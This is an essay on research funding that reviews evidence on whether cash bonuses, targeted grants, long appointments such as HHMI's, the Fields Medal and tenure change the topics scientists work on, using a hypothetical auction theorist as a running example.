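Universities in several countries have paid scientists for publishing papers. Times Higher Education's *Chinese scholars ‘win up to £127,000’ for papers in top journals* put the average Chinese award for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* at \$43,783 in 2016, up from \$26,212 in 2008. The average professor in China earned \$8,600 a year, so one paper could bring in about five years' salary. A paper in *PNAS*, a respected but less exclusive journal, earned \$3,513. Retraction Watch's *Paid to publish* (2017) used an informal search to find cash prizes at institutions in other countries, including one worth almost \$14,000 a paper.

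Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, used papers submitted to *Science* from 2000 through 2009 to compare three incentives: cash bonuses for authors, which were common in China, South Korea and Turkey; extra money for departments that published well, as in Britain; and career rewards for individuals. Cash bonuses raised the number of papers submitted but not the number published, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011).

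This matches the pattern that Cerasoli and colleagues found for quantity and quality. It isn't evidence of crowding out, though, because nobody measured the scientists' interest in their work and the bonuses did not stop. Some of the extra submissions may have been papers that would otherwise have gone straight to a less famous journal. If so, the bonus changed only where scientists sent those papers, much as relabelling changes only the title of a proposal. Retraction Watch also reports fears that such bonuses encourage fraud, including fake peer reviews.

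A German reform of professors' pay offers a cleaner test. A law passed in 2002 moved universities from essentially fixed salaries, which rose with age, to pay that depends on research performance. Erina Ytsma's *Performance pay in academia* (2015) compares professors who took their first tenured post just before the change, and so stayed on the old scale, with those who started just after it. The two groups should be alike in most other respects.

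In *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation*, Ytsma found that performance pay attracted more productive academics to the new system and increased the quantity of research. In terms of Hallam's hours, the gain from pay was larger than any loss from curiosity, at least for the number of papers. However, the money continued, so there was no later unpaid period to show what the professors would have done without it. People who dislike performance pay could also have avoided the jobs that offered it. Huffman and Bognanno raise this possibility about workers in general: if people whose motivation survives a bonus also seek out jobs that offer one, the harm will look smaller than it would if everybody had to accept such jobs.

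The German bonuses went mainly to professors whom a university wanted to attract or keep, and the 2019 version of Ytsma's paper describes the bonuses for performance on the job as weaker and later. A professor could therefore earn more by becoming attractive to rival universities, through work on any topic those universities valued. Inside Higher Ed reported that bonuses made up just over a quarter of the average German academic's salary, and that the most productive researchers became more concentrated in the same departments. The reform influenced where professors worked. Ytsma's results concern how much they published and who their colleagues were, and do not show whether any of them took up a new problem.

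Pénin (2012), in *Motivation crowding-out*, reviewed the theory as it applies to science. When people have many motives besides salary, as researchers do, the theory predicts that bonuses could lower their overall motivation, a "hidden cost" that would not appear in a university's accounts. Pénin derived testable propositions from this argument, which give reason to look for crowding out among scientists but don't establish that it occurs.

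### Salaries, payment by results and research costs

The foundation could pay Hallam a salary, a fee for each result, or the cost of her research. The experiments provide much more evidence about fees than about the other two, but people who warn that money corrupts scientists' curiosity often treat all money alike.

Most of the experiments tested fees for results, whether the result was a puzzle, a cookie or a text message. If the foundation paid Hallam \$20,000 for each paper on infections, it would copy the design that raises the most concern. She would have reason to write more and shorter papers and to add a few sentences about hospitals to papers on auctions, and she might stop when the fees ended. Nobody has yet shown that this happens to scientists. But the fees would probably increase the number of papers without necessarily improving their quality, and they could weaken her motivation,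 so they are a poor way to build a lasting interest.

A salary is different because it doesn't rise or fall with each piece of work. All 39 festival workers received \$18 an hour, including those who did not lose motivation, so the experiment is not evidence against wages as such. Professors already live on salaries, and their willingness to accept lower pay for freedom suggests that their interest survives this. But a salary supplement that Hallam would lose if she left the topic has a condition attached, which makes it closer to the rewards for merely taking part in a task. Those rewards produced the largest fall in Deci and colleagues' review.

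The effect of paying research costs is the hardest to judge, because none of these experiments paid for equipment or assistants. Hallam can't take research funding home, so it gives her less reason to think that she is working for the cash. The University of New South Wales in Canberra seems to have taken this approach, rewarding papers in *Nature* or *Science* with up to A\$10,000 in extra funding. Research Professional News listed the scheme alongside the Chinese bonuses as a reward for the journals researchers publish in. Self-determination theory would still predict some harm if the grant came with a fixed question, a prescribed method and quarterly milestones, since Hallam could feel as controlled by those as by a fee. This prediction needs testing on actual grants.

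Crowding out also requires that a scientist already be interested in the problem, which is why the experimenters choose tasks that people enjoy. Hallam has never thought much about hospital infections, so she has little interest for payment to weaken. The risk is greater with an epidemiologist who already studies them in her spare time, who is also the most likely to apply. Payment probably posed a similar risk for the Swedish applicants who were moving towards the funder's topic whether or not they won a grant.

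A foundation with more good applicants than money could test whether payment weakens scientists' interest in a problem such as hospital infections. It could choose among the best applicants by lottery, pay the winners for five years, and then wait another three before comparing how much the winners and losers were publishing on the subject. The winners would have better data and more experience, so if they were publishing less than the losers, lost interest would be a likely reason.

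## Grants offered for a set topic in health, energy and strategic research

The foundation's lottery would take eight years to give an answer. In the meantime, its directors can look at targeted calls that other funders have already issued. Economists have used records of these calls to estimate how much the money changed applicants' research. The three most direct studies cover medical research at the NIH, clean energy research funded by the US government, and science and engineering funded by a Swedish foundation. In all three, participating scientists moved towards the funder's topic, but it is much less clear how much of that movement the money caused.

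### What NIH applicants charge for a new topic

Scientists can seek NIH grants by proposing their own projects in an open competition or by answering a targeted call, for which the agency sets funds aside. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Calls are usually broader than the concern that prompted them. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, the NIH requested a Zika vaccine as part of a call for countermeasures against many pathogens.

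Myers estimated the price of a change of topic in two ways. The first compares the two kinds of competition. If tailoring a project to a call cost nothing, scientists would crowd into whichever competition paid better until both were equally attractive. A lasting gap in what applicants can expect to win therefore reveals what they lose by adjusting their work. Suppose a call is worth \$50,000 a year more, in expectation, than an open competition, and that the projects people propose for it lie 0.05 standard deviations further from their past work. The price of moving one standard deviation is then

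$$\frac{50{,}000}{0.05} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ dollars a year}$$

These inputs are invented, but real targeted grants are somewhat larger than open ones. Within the same research area and year, they paid about 8% more. When Myers compared grants to the same scientist, the targeted ones were about 22% larger in the first year and 12% larger over the whole grant. The method attributes the entire gap to the change of topic. It will therefore overstate the cost of redirection if scientists also dislike calls for some other reason, such as having only one chance to apply, and understate it if they like calls for some other reason.

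The second estimate comes from who applied. Myers formed 20.2 million pairs, each made up of one scientist and one call that the scientist could have entered. On average a scientist entered about one call in 1,800. The model behind the estimate is

$$\text{Entry}_{ij} = F(s_{ij}) + G(p_j) + \delta\,\hat{n}_{ij} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between scientist $i$'s past work and call $j$, $p_j$ is the money set aside for the call, and $\hat{n}_{ij}$ is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The price of a change of topic is the amount of extra money that raises the chance of entry by as much as a given loss of similarity lowers it.

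Nobody records how many rivals a scientist expects, so Myers estimated the number. He first predicted each scientist's chance of entering from the similarity scores and the size of the call. For each scientist, he then added up everyone else's predicted chances and used the sum in the model as the expected number of rivals. This works if a rival's past papers affect a scientist's decision only by making the rival more likely to enter. The table gives the change in entries per 10,000 scientists, against an average of 5.5.

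| Change of one standard deviation | Ignoring rivals | Allowing for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Call closer to the scientist's past work | +16.2 | +17.5 |
| More money set aside for the call | +2.4 | +4.1 |

The estimated effect of money is smaller when the model ignores the competitors that a large call attracts. Even when the model accounts for them, a funder would need to add about 4.3 standard deviations of money to offset a one-standard-deviation drop in similarity between the call's topic and a scientist's past work. Myers also scored similarity in other ways, such as averaging over all of a scientist's past papers, and found ratios of roughly three to six.

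Applicants are mostly scientists whose work was already close to the topic of the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's article, being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applies as being at the 80th percentile.

Calls still change what scientists as a group propose. Myers measured this with software from the US National Library of Medicine that assigns subject terms to a text. For a call on tools for studying the microbes that live on the human body, it assigned "Genomics" and "Biofilms", but also less useful terms such as "Goals" and "Bias". He therefore kept only terms from scientific categories, and compared those that had appeared in one call with those that had appeared in none. Applications on the targeted subjects rose by 8–10%. Experienced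 investigators responded about half as strongly as newcomers, which suggests that a foundation would have to offer a senior scientist about twice as much money to get the same response.

### Why the published prices differ

Myers revised his estimates over several years, and people quote different versions. His 2017 doctoral thesis has two price estimates. His 2018 working paper has another, and the appendix to the 2020 article repeats part of it.

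| Version | Change of topic | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 thesis | one standard deviation | \$1.6 million in expected grant value |
| 2017 thesis | 10% in similarity | 48% more funds, or \$1.2 million |
| 2018 working paper | one standard deviation | four times the funds, an extra \$1 million a year |
| 2020 article, appendix | one standard deviation | four times the expected funding |

If 48% more funds is \$1.2 million, the typical grant in the thesis was worth \$2.5 million. This fits the American Council on Science and Health's statement that targeted grants typically last four years and pay \$2–3 million. The 2018 price comes to \$4 million over four years, two and a half times the thesis figure for the same shift in topic. The thesis also implies that 1% more funds moves a topic by about 0.2%, twice the response that Myers later reported.

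Expected grant value is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. To add \$1.6 million in expected value, a call would have to offer \$3.2 million more if applicants had an even chance of winning, or \$8 million more if they had a one-in-five chance. A foundation that offered Hallam a guaranteed grant would need to add only \$1.6 million, but it would lose the chance to compare her with other applicants.

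Budgeting with any one of these numbers would be unwise. All of them put the cost of a step of one standard deviation at millions of dollars over the life of a grant, even though the step is small. With four times the usual funding, the virologist who had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would be as willing to study simian immunodeficiency virus as dengue.

Myers gives a second example, from economics. After a scientist publishes on whether large drug companies discover drugs more efficiently, an average next project would be about how experience and alliances affect drug development. A project one standard deviation further away would be about how Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, affects drug companies' research. All three projects are about the pharmaceutical industry.

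### Pricing a more distant topic

Moving from frequency auctions to hospital infections is a much bigger change, say three standard deviations beyond Hallam's usual next project. The 2018 figures imply an ordinary grant of about \$330,000 a year, since adding \$1 million quadruples it. The foundation could extend the estimate by assuming that each further standard deviation either adds another \$1 million a year or quadruples the funds.

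| Distance | Each step adds \$1 million | Each step quadruples the funds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | \$1.3 million a year | \$1.3 million a year |
| 2 standard deviations | \$2.3 million a year | \$5.3 million a year |
| 3 standard deviations | \$3.3 million a year | \$21.3 million a year |

Over five years the foundation would pay about \$17 million under the first assumption and about \$107 million under the second. Both fit the estimate equally well because they give the same price for the first step. Hallam is also a senior professor, and if she responds half as strongly as a newcomer, even \$17 million is too low.

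One reason to distrust either number is that almost nobody in the NIH records made such a move. The applicants came overwhelmingly from the top few percentiles of similarity, so the data contain almost no information about what would persuade other scientists.

The similarity score also can't fall below zero, which is the score for any two documents that share no terms. Marine biology and hospital epidemiology might both score zero with auction design, though Hallam could probably learn the mathematics of epidemics much faster than she could learn to identify sea worms. A standard deviation is a reasonable unit for comparing vaccine projects with one another, but a poor measure of how long a real retraining would take.

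The value of a grant also depends on what a researcher can use it for. Research funds are useful to a virologist who has to replace equipment and house monkeys. Hallam needs some data, a couple of assistants and time off from teaching, so she would struggle to spend \$3 million a year, let alone \$21 million. Beyond some point, more research money is worth nothing to her. A larger salary might work where a larger grant would not, but Myers's applicants were not choosing between salaries.

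The errors don't all go in the same direction. Much of the cost of switching topics comes only once. After Hallam had spent two years learning epidemiology, her second paper on infections would cost far less than her first, so the full switch could cost less than the sum of its steps. A foundation that asked her directly what she would need and paid for a year of preparation would learn more than it could from either column.

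### What targeted grants produced

The NIH paid more for targeted research, but Myers's 2020 article concludes that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost. As partial evidence, its appendix compares applicants to targeted calls with applicants to open competitions. Beforehand, they had published an average of 17.3 and 17.5 papers respectively as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors in medicine. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published 10.3 such papers on average and the others 9.0.

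That is 14% more papers. If the grants that led to them cost 8% more, each paper would be about 5% cheaper, but this calculation is rough because the averages include applicants who lost. A simple comparison also cannot separate the effect of the grant from differences between the applicants. Myers therefore used each application's distance from the funding line to estimate the effect of winning. With his full set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised one measure, the average standing of the journals in which the scientists later published, by about 7%. The effects of the two kinds of grant were statistically indistinguishable.

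Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, also interpret Myers's results on publication counts to mean that targeted grants lead to more papers because of the science and the scientists they attract, and that the format of the grant adds little. If so, a larger programme might not do as well, because it has to recruit lower-ranked applicants.

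They also cite Carayol and Lanoë's study of a French agency that ran both kinds of competition. Research funded through themed calls attracted fewer citations than research funded through open calls, but scientists on themed grants widened their circle of co-authors more. Neither result overturns Myers's, since the French agency covered the social sciences as well as the natural sciences. Together, the results suggest that targeted calls don't automatically produce better or worse research.

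### Energy grants for people from other fields

Nearly all NIH applicants were already medical scientists. Clean energy is a better place to look for scientists who change fields, because it draws on chemistry, physics, biology and engineering. The US Department of Energy also has an agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), that explicitly aims to bring new scientists into the subject.

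Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared ARPA-E with other programmes at the Department of Energy and at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic science. They scored how close the text of each funded scientist's publications was to the grant's topic, and did the same for matched scientists without a grant. After the award, the funded scientists moved closer to the topic than their matches did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for general calls from the NSF's traditional directorates. They conclude that efforts to attract new researchers can succeed.

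This is the most encouraging of the three studies for Hallam's foundation, but part of the difference between programmes may come from how closely their grantees' work matched the call at the start. Suppose the highest realistic score with a clean energy call is 80. A battery chemist who starts at 70 can gain at most 10 points, however faithfully she follows the call, while a semiconductor physicist who starts at 20 can gain 60. A programme that chooses more physicists will show more movement even if its grants influence each person equally.

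A funder might reasonably reply that choosing the right recipients is the point, since nobody can redirect a scientist who already works on the problem. The NSF's general calls seem to have spent much of their money on people who were already close to the topic. A foundation can control whom it funds, so if ARPA-E's choice of recipients explains the difference, a foundation interested in infections would look for mathematicians who have never worked on them, whereas if ARPA-E's money is more persuasive, the foundation would copy its contracts.

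Researchers who move to a new field also leave a gap in their old one, which a study of only the new field cannot detect. The Sloan Foundation, which funded the work by Popp and his colleague Daniel Acuna, wanted to know whether established researchers would switch to energy and so abandon other subjects. If Hallam leaves auctions, the foundation gains an epidemiologist, but the regulators who sell frequencies lose someone who knew how to design the sale. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many other people could do each job.

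The study's main weakness is its matching, because a physicist who applies to ARPA-E may already have been turning towards energy. Data on what rejected applicants went on to study would help show whether the grant itself changed applicants' research.

### Rejected applicants in Sweden

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave Mancuso and Broström data on all 21 of its framework calls from 2011 to 2018, which covered subjects such as cybersecurity, infection biology and materials for energy. The calls attracted 1,234 applications, of which 611 went to outside reviewers and 152 won grants.

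Their similarity score, like the one Myers used, gives rare words more weight. It also compresses the vocabulary into 200 combinations of words that tend to occur together, and treats each combination as a topic. A paper about bidding can therefore score close to a call about auctions even if the two have few words in common. Mancuso and Broström scored every paper that a scientist published in the five years before and after the call, and averaged the scores over three-year periods to smooth out unusual years.

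The study compared applicants with scientists in Sweden who were publishing in the same subjects at the time of the call but did not apply. It matched the two groups on seniority, gender, publication record, earlier applications to the foundation and, most importantly, how similar their work was to the call in each of the five years before it. The groups had followed parallel paths until the call. The table shows how much further, in standard deviations, one group then moved towards the call than the other, and how many more papers it published a year.

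| Comparison | Extra similarity to the call | Extra papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 | 1.7 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 | 1.6 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016 | 0.9 |

The figures in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the two in the last row are not. A shift of 0.12 is modest. It would move a scientist from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile for closeness to the call. But rejected applicants shifted nearly as much without receiving any money from the foundation.

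Without the names of rejected applicants, Mancuso and Broström could only have compared funded scientists with matched outsiders. They would probably have found a shift of around 0.1 and credited it to the grants. The American estimate of ARPA-E's effect has the same weakness, because such a comparison can't separate the effect of the grant from the effect of being an applicant. ARPA-E's effect might still remain if its grantees were compared with rejected applicants.

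The zero in the last row is also uncertain, because there were only 152 winners. If the shift varies across scientists with a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing the winners with the 1,074 rejected applicants in the final data would reliably detect only an effect of the money of about 0.12 or more. That is as large as the entire shift among applicants. If a grant increased an applicant's shift by half, the study would probably not detect it.

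Mancuso and Broström checked whether winners might have published more papers on the topic while their extra staff diluted the average with papers on other subjects. This is unlikely, because winners did not publish significantly more papers in total. Among younger men, winners moved away from the call's topic relative to those who lost. That result was only weakly significant and came from a search through many subgroups, so I would not base policy on it. It does fit the authors' suggestion that able young scientists take the grant and then move on to other work.

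### The call, the proposal or the applicant

Mancuso and Broström favour the explanation that rejected applicants moved as far as grant winners because of the work of applying. A team that spends months on a proposal reads a new literature, meets possible collaborators and develops new ideas. If the foundation rejects the proposal, the team can take those ideas and contacts to another funder. Mancuso and Broström cite a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for collaboration between disciplines, who went on to publish more than comparable scientists whether or not they won.

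The Swedish data provide a little direct support. Applicants whose proposals passed the first screening moved slightly further toward the topic than those whose proposals did not, as one would expect if they had put in more work. But people already committed to the topic would also write better proposals, so the result fits selection just as well.

Selection is hard to rule out because published papers lag behind decisions. Suppose Hallam began reading about infections in the spring, the foundation announced its call in the autumn, and her first paper on infections came out two years later. In the data, she and her matched colleague would look identical until the call and then diverge, just as they would if the call had changed her topic. Matching on five years of publications doesn't help, because none of them would show her new interest. Mancuso and Broström expect this to happen less with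 targeted calls than with open ones, where applicants can submit what they are already doing. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it, and the version published in 2026, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, does not claim to have fully separated selection from the effect of the call.

The call itself might also change what scientists study, if they take it as a sign of where money, jobs and colleagues will be in ten years and start moving toward its subject before writing a proposal. The Swedish comparison would understate this effect, because its comparison group includes people who read the call and didn't apply. Myers's analysis of whole subjects captures the effect better, because the rise of 8–10% includes proposals from any scientist who responded to a call by sending the NIH a proposal on its subject, whatever the reason. But that analysis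 counted proposals, which are the easiest thing for scientists to relabel.

The NIH has almost stopped issuing funding announcements, according to *How NIH went from 756 funding announcements to 14 in two years*, written by someone who drafted them for 22 years. The writer expects research on rare diseases to suffer, since few people propose such studies unless the agency signals an interest. This may be a natural test of whether announcements work mainly as signals. If they do, work on those diseases should shrink even where the total budget holds up, though other changes at the NIH since 2025 will make the result hard to interpret.

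The explanations lead to different spending plans. If writing proposals changes what scientists study, the foundation could issue several calls, help applicants form teams, and treat the grants as a kind of prize for the best applicants. Mancuso and Broström suggest that funders who believe this might relax their checks on whether winners stick to the plan. If selection explains the shift, the same programme would mostly identify scientists who were already interested in the topic. Even if proposal writing does change agendas, funders must make enough awards to attract proposals. The Swedish foundation funded one application in eight. If it had funded one in a hundred, few busy scientists would have applied.

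A funder could separate the explanations at little cost. It could list 200 suitable mathematicians and economists, invite a random half to a paid workshop to draft proposals, and fund a random half of the good drafts. Comparing the invited researchers with the rest would show the effect of the invitation and the drafting, and comparing the funded drafts with the unfunded ones would show the effect of the money. Most agencies won't choose winners at random, but a small foundation with too many good applicants has less to lose by doing so.

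### What happens when the money ends

A shift in topic has to last to count as redirection, and Myers and the Swedish team obtained different results on whether it does. Winners of targeted NIH grants at first published papers close to the call. As Mancuso and Broström describe Myers's findings, the winners moved towards the topic more than rejected applicants did, but the difference faded after about five years. The Swedish applicants' shift grew for about three years and then levelled off, with no sign of a reversal by the fifth year. Both patterns make sense if the Swedish applicants were moving for their own reasons and the NIH winners were moving for the money. They could also result from differences between the agencies, fields or similarity scores.

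Ordinary economics predicts that people do less of a task once the payment stops, so a shift that fades isn't evidence of crowding out. None of these studies tested for crowding out, but researchers could use the records to check whether past winners ended up further from the topic than rejected applicants who had started at the same distance.

Much of the apparent shift in a scientist's research during a targeted grant may be a side project. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports on a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study of targeted programmes at the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation, which covered everything the lead scientists published before, during and after their grants. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the scientists' work as a whole changed gradually, and by about as much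 as that of scientists whose grants had no set topic.

A small sample is unlikely to explain the weak result. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a conference abstract, covers a related data set that adds a Danish charity, the Novo Nordisk Foundation. It lists 100 targeted programmes with over 10,000 grants and 70 other programmes with over 80,000. An average over so many programmes could still hide a few that work, and RoRI notes that "targeted funding" covers many different designs. RoRI also considered only publications, so advising a health ministry or filing a patent on the topic would not count as a move.

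A grant can succeed on its own terms and still leave a scientist's agenda unchanged. Suppose Hallam publishes four papers a year. With the foundation's grant she writes one on infections and three on auctions, and when the grant ends she stops working on infections. A reviewer who read only the papers that thank the foundation would take her for an epidemiologist, but her full list of papers would show that she was still mainly an auction theorist. If the foundation wants a lasting change, it should probably judge the grant by her whole output three years after the last payment.

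A scientist might return to her old field partly because her work tends to be noticed most where she is known. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, reviews a study by Hill and colleagues which found that researchers who switch topics receive fewer citations. The Swiss applicants in Ayoubi's study published more papers, but they too received fewer citations for each. Citations affect promotions and future grants, so after five years of fewer citations a scientist may find her old field attractive.

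The evidence on switching is mixed. Alnor also describes work by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, who found that biomedical researchers had more influence if they concentrated on a few subjects within any three-year period, but also if they changed subjects from one period to the next. In physics, Yu and colleagues found that researchers who changed direction more between early and late career gained more in citations. This may mean that moving once and then concentrating does researchers much less harm than dividing their attention. People who make a large change and fail at it may also publish too little to appear in such data.

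Alnor's own analysis of nearly a million biomedical papers compares teams rather than individuals. Papers were more likely to be among the 5% most cited if the team had done more past work on the paper's topic (experience) or if that topic made up a larger share of its past work (specialisation). The link with experience was markedly stronger. Both links also appeared in two much smaller samples with stricter controls. These are correlations, so they don't show that a funder who assembles an experienced team will get better papers.

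The distinction between specialisation and experience is still useful to someone planning to bring in outsiders. Suppose an epidemiologist has written 30 papers, all on infections, and Hallam has written 40, all on auctions. If they write a paper on infections together, the team's specialisation is 30 out of 70, or 43%, compared with 100% for the epidemiologist alone. Its experience is still 30 papers. If Hallam wrote the paper alone, both figures would be zero. So if readers and reviewers respond to experience, a team loses little by adding a newcomer, and most of the loss falls on newcomers who work alone.

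## Long grants and honours that leave the topic open

The health, energy and Swedish programmes all attached a topic to their money. Hallam's foundation could instead fund her for several years without naming a topic, and hope that she looks beyond auctions. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical research, does something like this for the scientists it appoints. Universities do it when they grant tenure, as do prize committees when they award honours so prestigious that the winners no longer need to prove themselves.

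### Why a forgiving funder gets riskier work

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. If it had failed, he would have lost his grant. It succeeded within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso open *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) with this story and ask whether more scientists would take such risks if they were penalized less for failing.

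Their prediction comes from an earlier theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three. Suppose Hallam's funding could run for three terms. If she stays with auctions, she gets an important result in 60% of terms. If she tries infections, she has a 40% chance of a result in the first term. If she succeeds, she learns how to work on the subject and gets a result in every later term. If she fails, she goes back to auctions. The table shows how many important results she can expect.

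| | Stays with auctions | Tries infections first |
|---|---|---|
| Funder overlooks a failed first term | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Funder drops her after a failed first term | 1.32 | 1.20 |

The scientist does better to try studying infections if her funder is forgiving, and to stay with her current topic if the funder is strict, although the science is the same in both cases. Forgiveness alone would also let her do nothing for a term, so Manso's theory adds a reward for long-term success. It also calls for prompt feedback, which keeps scientists from spending years on a bad idea.

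HHMI's terms come close to this recipe, and those of the standard NIH grant do not.

| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | three to five years | usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| What the money supports | a project with set deliverables | a person, who may change projects |
| First review | as strict as later ones | fairly lax |
| If the funder does not renew | the money stops | two more years of reduced support |
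| Feedback | some, at renewal | detailed, from eminent scientists |

Azoulay and colleagues checked that HHMI behaves as it promises. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had published more highly cited papers were more likely to be renewed at the second review, but not at the first.

### Howard Hughes investigators and their closest matches

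The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Universities nominate the candidates, and the researchers had no list of the runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizewinners worked in the same fields, but their prizes were small one-off grants, so they still depended mainly on NIH funding.

The HHMI appointees had stronger records from the start, averaging 17 papers among the 5% most cited, against 10 for the prize winners. The researchers therefore estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record, and gave more weight to prize winners who more closely resembled appointees. A prize winner with a chance $p$ gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, so someone with an even chance counts as one person and someone with a one-in-ten chance counts as a ninth of a person. The researchers left out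 four appointees whose records were too strong to match with any prize winner's, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then compared the before-and-after change in the two groups, a method called difference in differences.

| Papers published | HHMI advantage before matching | HHMI advantage after matching and comparing changes |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 39% |
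| 25% most cited | 67% | 31% |
| 5% most cited | 108% | 55% |
| 1% most cited | 162% | 97% |

Much of the raw advantage came from HHMI's choice of people. The remaining advantage is still large, and largest for the most cited papers. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments and diverged only in the fourth or fifth, so a review at three years would have found no effect.

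If the appointees were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted "flops", papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment, and found about a third more of them among HHMI investigators. But people who publish more will have more flops even without taking more risks. By the same statistical methods, the HHMI investigators published about 25% more papers overall, so the share of their papers that flopped rose by less than a tenth, which is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the increase in the number of flops suggests.

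The important question for Hallam's foundation is whether the investigators changed their subjects. The researchers compared the subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers before and after the appointments. Both groups changed most of their terms over the decade, and the HHMI investigators changed slightly more. Of the HHMI investigators' later terms, 8.5% had appeared on their earlier papers, against 10.4% for the prize winners, and a gap remained after matching. The HHMI investigators' topics were also newer to science, but only by about seven months, or 3% of an average age of 23 years.

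Interviews with eight current and former investigators show more clearly what changed in their research. Some took up a new disease, such as autism in place of Huntington's, while others switched from yeast to mice or from cell biology to chemistry. Several waited for their first renewal before trying anything new.

The study cannot show which part of the package mattered. HHMI also gives generous budgets, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues also could not rule out that the juries are good at spotting people who are about to branch out, which would be the same selection problem as in the Swedish study.

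The European Research Council (ERC) also gives long, generous grants, and researchers have compared its winners with rejected applicants. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, found that the grants led to more highly novel work only among early-career scientists, partly because those the ERC rejected became more cautious. Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, in *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, found no gain in novelty over equally excellent applicants without funding. Neither study shows whether ERC winners changed topic, since a paper can be novel for science without being on a new subject for its author. But the findings make it risky to assume that any long grant will have HHMI's effect on senior scientists.

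In a Japanese comparison of competitive project grants with block funds that institutions distribute internally, high-status scientists did more novel work with the competitive grants, according to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025). This is further evidence that funding with few conditions does not reliably make eminent scientists more adventurous.

### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

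The Fields Medal is the most prestigious award in mathematics. Winners receive only about \$15,000, but they also get job offers, invitations and a secure reputation. A committee awards two to four medals every four years to mathematicians no older than 40. John Charles Fields, who founded the award, wanted it to encourage "further achievement on the part of the recipients".

In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) tested whether winning the Fields Medal changes mathematicians' later work by comparing 47 medallists with 43 mathematicians who could easily have won. The medal's age limit excludes some strong candidates. For example, Oded Schramm was born three weeks too early to qualify in 2002, and according to his New York Times obituary, he would otherwise almost certainly have won. To choose the comparison group, Borjas and Doran listed 86 winners of six other major mathematics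 prizes who had never received the medal, then kept the 43 whose work had drawn the most citations per year while they were eligible.

Both groups published three to four papers a year before the medal was decided. Afterwards the medallists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, or 24% fewer counting only years in which they published. They also took on slightly fewer doctoral students. Their papers drew fewer citations too, though the citation data covered only a limited set of journals, mainly in mathematics, and may have missed some of the attention their work received in other subjects.

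To measure how often mathematicians moved into new fields, Borjas and Doran sorted their papers into the American Mathematical Society's 73 fields of mathematics and related subjects. They counted as familiar the two fields in which each person had published most by the time of the medal, plus the 15 fields closest to each of those two, judged by how often papers in one field cite papers in the other. Before the medal, about 5% of papers by both medallists and contenders fell outside their familiar fields. Afterwards the share rose to 10% among the contenders and 25% among the medallists.

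Papers in an unfamiliar field take longer to write, by about 0.2 years each. At four papers a year, and with the medal raising the share of unfamiliar papers by about 15 percentage points, the lost time is

$$0.15 \times 4 \times 0.2 = 0.12 \text{ years}$$

or 12% of each year, which is half of the 24% decline. The calculation is rough. With the lowest and highest of Borjas and Doran's own estimates, the answer would range from about two fifths to four fifths. It also leaves out attempts at a new subject that never produced a paper. The rest of the decline could be leisure, travel, committee work or anything else that fame brings.

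The papers that Fields medallists wrote in new areas may matter more than the ones they did not write. Stephen Smale, who won for work on the geometry of many-dimensional spaces, turned to oscillators, which a young physicist of the time thought absurdly elementary for him. His work on them helped lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. René Thom went on to develop catastrophe theory, and David Mumford moved to the mathematics of vision.

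HHMI investigators published more after their appointments, while Fields medallists published less after their awards. One reason could be that HHMI investigators face a demanding second review, whereas the medal is permanent. Another is that HHMI pays for laboratories and staff, which increase what a biologist can produce, while a mathematician needs little equipment. Borjas and Doran warn that prizes in laboratory sciences may work differently for this reason.

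### Tenure and the Nobel Prize

Far more scientists get tenure than medals. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. They grouped each person's papers into topics according to which ones cited the same sources. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one, but almost nobody switched topics completely. After tenure, the academics' work became more novel and was less often highly cited.

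These figures are correlations, and they lack the comparison a funder would most want. Many academics would start something new in any five-year period, and the rise in novelty shows no sharp break at tenure. The foundation can also offer Hallam little extra job security, because she got hers long ago.

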